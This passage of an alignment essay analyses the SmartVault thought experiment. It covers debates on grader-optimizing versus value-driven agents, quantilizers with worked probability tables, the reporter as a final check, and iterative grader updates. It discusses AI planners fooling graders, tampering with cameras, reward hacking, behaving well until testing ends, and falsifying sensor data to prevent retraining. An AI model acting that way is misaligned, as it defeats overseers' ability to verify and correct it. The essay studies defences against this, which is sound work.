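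Dai then asked whether such an agent still takes the best of the plans it considers, with some risk that one of them is deceptive. People search in this limited way and still join cults and fall for scams. Some destructive ideologies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and so might come across as many dangerous ideas.

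Turner partly conceded this, saying that Dai's argument about religions had made him think dangerous ideas are more common. But he noted that in most of these cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts. He also distinguished between meeting a deceptive plan by accident and looking for one. He said that he considers at most three plans in most of his planning, and that a thoughtful agent will steer away from lines of thought likely to mislead it.

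The distinction matters because a planner that looks for errors can find ones that a random search would never reach. But accidental errors are enough to lose a diamond. Another commenter imagined that the hard-working boy reads popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more diligent, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. As with the chilled vault door, the error is in the model of the world, and the boy isn't trying to fool anyone.

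Considering only three plans limits such accidents, by the selection bound, if the plans are ordinary. But if only 1 plan in 1,000,000 protects the diamond, three random plans will almost never include one that does. To protect the diamond, the agent needs a way to generate unusually good candidates, and the process that produced that ability has already done most of the selecting.

### Whether values are easier to get right than grades

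Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, generalizes this point. He argues that any AI capable enough to be very useful carries out strongly selected plans, however its thinking works. Nearly every alignment proposal is meant to make people's information about what is good determine what the plans are selected for. If that goes slightly wrong, strong selection produces bad outcomes. An agent that optimizes grades fails by finding a plan that tricks the grader, while an agent that pursues its own values fails because training instilled the wrong ones. Shah objects that Turner describes the first danger in detail but does not compare it with the second.

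His example is a boy who learns to value challenging work instead of hard work and good behavior. He signs up for harder and harder courses, and his grades fall. An AI that is supposed to value diamonds could go wrong in the same way. If it once shows its trainers a picture of diamonds and they reward it because they think the diamonds are real, it may learn to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with quartz.

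Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. People love their mothers for decades without having an exactly correct form of love, and a small change in how they feel seldom turns it into something monstrous. But one large error in a grader is enough to ruin the result if an actor is looking for it. He added that an agent that truly cares about diamonds makes them, but combining a grader that truly cares about diamonds with an actor that truly wants high grades does not produce a system that makes diamonds.

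Shah worried about values that point at the wrong thing, such as pictures, because the agent will then pursue pictures with all its ability. He did not claim that slightly imperfect values lead to disaster. He also pointed out that a grader does not have to be perfect either, only good enough that the particular agent cannot exploit its mistakes. And he doubted that an agent with its own values escapes the need for careful evaluation. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a way to save energy by letting in some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and with a very large number of factories, even a tiny saving adds up. Its search for savings is in effect a search for weak points in its own concept of a diamond. Turner answered that such an agent at least wants to avoid mistakes about diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high grades seeks them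 out.

Turner seems right that the two kinds of agent differ in this respect. If engineers could reliably produce an agent that cares about the diamond, it would have no reason to look for states that the reporter gets wrong, and the standard for the reporter would be much lower. But somebody has to train that agent, and Turner accepts that a grader may supply the rewards. He objects to agents that pursue the grade once trained. In a later comment, someone who appears to be Shah points out that if the agent puts a picture in front of its camera during training and the trainers cannot tell, they reward it and produce an agent that values pictures.

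A trustworthy reporter would prevent this, so changing the planner moves the need for a reporter from planning to training. The reporter's task is then easier, because it has to be right only about the states that come up in training, not every state that a later search could reach. But a familiar problem remains, because training on states where people are never fooled does not distinguish an agent that cares about the diamond from one that cares about what people will believe about it. The later comment adds that an agent's values might also change as it learns more and becomes more capable, and compares this to people, many of whom would probably harm themselves if they could edit their own brains.

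The exchange consists of thought experiments and doesn't establish whether instilling the right values is harder than building a good enough grader. Turner has outlined a way to train an agent that values diamonds and sees no fundamental obstacle to it, but the outline is far from a method that a vault's owner could use. Engineers who keep an ordinary planner have more modest options.

### Sampling from a trusted distribution

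Jessica Taylor proposed one of these options, the quantilizer, in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of plans that people consider fairly safe and draws at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of it, rather than choosing the highest-scoring plan as a maximizer would. With *q* = 1/100, it picks a random plan from the best 1%.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer exactly. Let *P*(*a*) be the baseline probability of plan *a*, and let the cutoff be the score that separates the top fraction *q* of that probability from the rest. The quantilizer picks each plan above the cutoff with probability *P*(*a*)/*q* and never picks one below it. Plans exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to *P*(*a*).

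No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the baseline. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that plan *a* does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *P*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

In the selection bound, a quantilizer fixes *c* at 1/*q*. This limit holds even if the score is badly wrong or an adversary designed it. *Embedded Agency* compares the baseline to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple without inspecting any, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad ones.

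In the vault example, 1 plan in 1,000,000 protects the diamond and 1 in 100,000 gets a false "safe" answer. A quantilizer that ranks plans by the reporter's yes/no answer gives the following results.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a wrongly approved plan | Chance of a good plan | Chance of a plan that the reporter rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
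| 1/10,000 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1/90,909 | 91% | 9% | 0% |

At *q* = 1/1,000, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of drawing a wrongly approved plan and at most a 0.1% chance of drawing a good one. The top thousandth of the baseline contains every approved plan and about 90 times as many rejected ones. If the vault does nothing when the quantilizer draws a rejected plan, it will do nothing 98.9% of the time. The quantilizer therefore acts less often than the filtering planner, but when it does act, the plan is bad 10 times in 11, the same rate as before.

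The bound also depends on how much harm the baseline causes. During a robbery, nearly every plan in this baseline loses the diamond, so a bound of 1,000 times the baseline risk does not limit the chance of losing it. Quantilizing helps against harms that the baseline almost never causes. Suppose 1 baseline plan in 100 million sets off an explosion that destroys the neighborhood. With *q* = 1/1,000, the chance that the quantilizer causes the explosion is at most 1 in 100,000 per use. If the owner runs it every day for ten years, the total risk is at most about 3.6%, which may still be too high.

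The quantilizer's success therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose engineers replace random plans with plans like those experienced guards would make, of which 1 in 100 stops the robbery, and the reporter's rate of false "safe" answers stays at 1 in 100,000. With *q* = 1/100, the quantilizer picks a good plan 99.9% of the time, but the simple filtering planner would do equally well with them. The improvement comes from the guards' knowledge, which makes good plans much more common than the reporter's errors.

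A baseline of human plans has another advantage. If engineers validated the reporter on plans from the same distribution, they can use the error rate they measured in the bound, without guessing how the reporter behaves on unfamiliar states. After 10,000 clean checks, they could use any *q* down to about 1/33 and keep the chance of a wrongly approved plan below 1%. However, a quantilizer can never pick a plan to which the baseline gives no probability, so it will miss the one defense that works if no guard would ever think of it.

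Engineers also need a way to get a description of the guards' behavior. A model trained to imitate guards might give a strange plan a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 when the true probability is zero, and the bound would then allow the quantilizer to pick that plan 1,000 times as often. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Turner raises the same problem and asks whether, if the baseline treats all plans as equally likely, the quantilizer could sample from any fraction of plans that mostly produce real diamonds. No such fraction exists in the example, because the reporter gives the same answer to good plans and fakes.

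Choosing *q* is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal can be wrong. It takes the reward threshold as given and leaves open when an agent could adjust it as it gains experience. To do so, the agent would need a way to tell whether its recent successes were real.

If the planner quantilizes whole plans with *q* = 1/10, no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely. If it instead quantilizes each step with *q* = 1/10, a ten-step plan can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, because the factors multiply. Engineers who want the tenfold limit to hold for a whole plan therefore have to quantilize whole plans rather than individual steps.

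*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that limiting the amount of optimization would greatly reduce performance, since it restricts planning across the board, and does not expect the benefit to justify that loss. The vault example supports this for hard tasks with a poor baseline. For tasks that people already do fairly well, choosing from the best 3% of their plans could be a worthwhile improvement with modest risk.

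The same paper is more favorable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that is never rewarded for results beyond a short horizon has no incentive to prepare a trick that benefits it only later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in which such training, combined with feedback on whether each action looks sensible, avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. In the SmartVault, a planner trained this way would gain nothing by rewiring a camera today to fool the owner next week. But somebody still has to approve each action, and if the reporter helps with that, its mistakes about single actions remain. An action whose harm appears only later can also be approved by accident.

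A quantilizer limits the chance of a first mistake but doesn't eliminate it, and the owner can add up that chance over every use. This is acceptable if the worst outcome is the theft of an insured diamond. If one bad plan could do permanent damage on a much larger scale, the bound is reassuring only when such plans are so rare in the baseline that the risk stays small after multiplying by 1/*q* and by the number of uses.

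### The reporter as a final check

Engineers could also keep the reporter out of the search. The planner would choose its plan by other means, such as the predicted video, and submit only that plan to the reporter. If the reporter returns "no", the vault does nothing and calls a person.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives a reason to prefer this. It discusses "helper" systems that train or check a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal, because training then optimizes it for the helper's output. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that only inspects its internals. The paper adds that the risk is greater when more computing power is available for developing an exploit and when the main system understands its own situation.

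Suppose 99% of the plans with the best-looking video involve tampering and 1% protect the diamond. The reporter approves every good plan and 1 in 1,000 of the tampering plans.

| How the owner uses the check | Chance of carrying out a bad plan | Chance of carrying out a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, then stop | 0.1% | 1% |
| Up to 10 plans | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| As many plans as it takes | 9% | 91% |

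Asking only once is very safe, but the vault hardly ever acts. An owner facing a robbery will want to see another plan after each "no". If he continues until a plan passes, he is using the final check to search for plans, just as the filtering planner does. With good plans 100 times rarer, that owner would carry out a bad plan about 91% of the time. Engineers can undo the separation more slowly by revising the planner whenever the reporter rejects too many of its plans. The reporter then helps train the planner, although nobody intended this.

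When the reporter serves strictly as a final check, the planner does not use it, so correcting the reporter does not change which plans the planner picks. Engineers can therefore measure the reporter's error rate on a sample of those plans, and that rate stays valid as long as the planner and its tasks stay the same. They would need trustworthy labels for what really happens under each plan, perhaps from trials in a replica of the vault.

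The reporter's error rate on ordinary states may not carry over to the states these plans produce, because choosing plans by their video can itself lead to states the reporter gets wrong. A planner that looks for convincing video selects plans that will make people believe the diamond is safe, and this is the kind of plan that can fool the "A or B" reporter. Such a reporter might therefore approve most of the tampering plans it receives, even though the planner never consulted it.

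The check also misses errors of the predictor, such as the chilled door, and harms that nobody asked about.

The reporter answers before the vault acts, so a correct "no" prevents even an irreversible loss. But if the reporter wrongly calls the first plan safe and that plan cannot be undone, the measure fails, because there is no later check. An owner who uses the reporter a few times for recoverable decisions can learn from its mistakes, but one who needs it to approve a single plan with permanent consequences depends entirely on it being right about that plan.

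### Updating the grader as the planner learns

If the planner is a trained network, its proposals change gradually, so the reporter may not need to be right about every reachable state at once. It might only need to be right about the plans the current planner is likely to propose, provided that engineers update the reporter before the planner starts proposing other plans.

Suppose engineers check the reporter on the planner's current proposals and find that at most 1 in 10,000 gets a false "safe" answer. They then train the planner for one round, in which no plan may become more than twice as likely. By the selection bound, at most 2 in 10,000 of the new proposals can get a false "safe" answer. The engineers then use proposals from the new planner to correct the reporter and bring the rate back down to 1 in 10,000. If they repeat this for 20 rounds, some plans may become about a million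 times as likely as they were at the start, but the rate never exceeds 2 in 10,000. With the original reporter, the bound would become useless after about 13 rounds.

At about 30,000 clean checks per round, 20 rounds would take at least 600,000 checks, which is a lot of work but finite. One commenter in a discussion of reward models argued that if a grader can be fooled, training will expose the weakness, people will see the results and correct them, and the only thing needed is more labels. On this view, a grader that isn't robust just needs more data, and larger models tend to need less. The commenter still saw many other reasons to work on robustness.

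Retraining the reporter on the planner's choices fails when people cannot recognize the bad plans, and updating it more often may then make it worse faster.

Turner objects to the related idea of making the actor and the grader smarter together. He argues that the common assumption that judging a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs plans to mislead it. In a separate debate about AI systems that supervise AI planners, Christiano asked why training that lets a planner handle situations unlike any it has seen would not help its supervisor just as much. It may well do so, but equal improvement is not necessarily enough. A planner that selects plans by the supervisor's answers needs only one error, so the supervisor has to avoid them all.

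The guarantee also assumes that the planner changes only in training. A planner that runs a wide search each time it is used can reach plans far from its usual proposals without any update to its weights. The reporter then has to be right about any plan the search reaches. The limit on each round must also apply to every plan, because a limit on the average divergence is too weak.

Serious failures may also appear suddenly. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in sequence as optimization gets stronger, with the adversarial form last. An adversary has a reason to behave well until testing is over, and an adversary that arises from the system's own optimization may not appear until that optimization is powerful. Twenty rounds of small, easily corrected mistakes would therefore be weak evidence about what will happen in the next round.

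Even if every round goes as planned, the engineers learn about some errors by making them. If they carry out 1,000 plans per round and 2 in 10,000 are wrongly approved, they should expect one loss about every five rounds and four losses over the whole process. These losses do little harm when the engineers use worthless stones in a replica vault, and each one improves the next reporter. But if they are guarding a single real diamond, the first loss ends the exercise. The method fails completely if the first wrongly approved plan stops people from noticing the mistake or retraining the reporter, for example by permanently feeding every sensor false data. The next round of corrections would never happen, or it would use labels that the plan had falsified.
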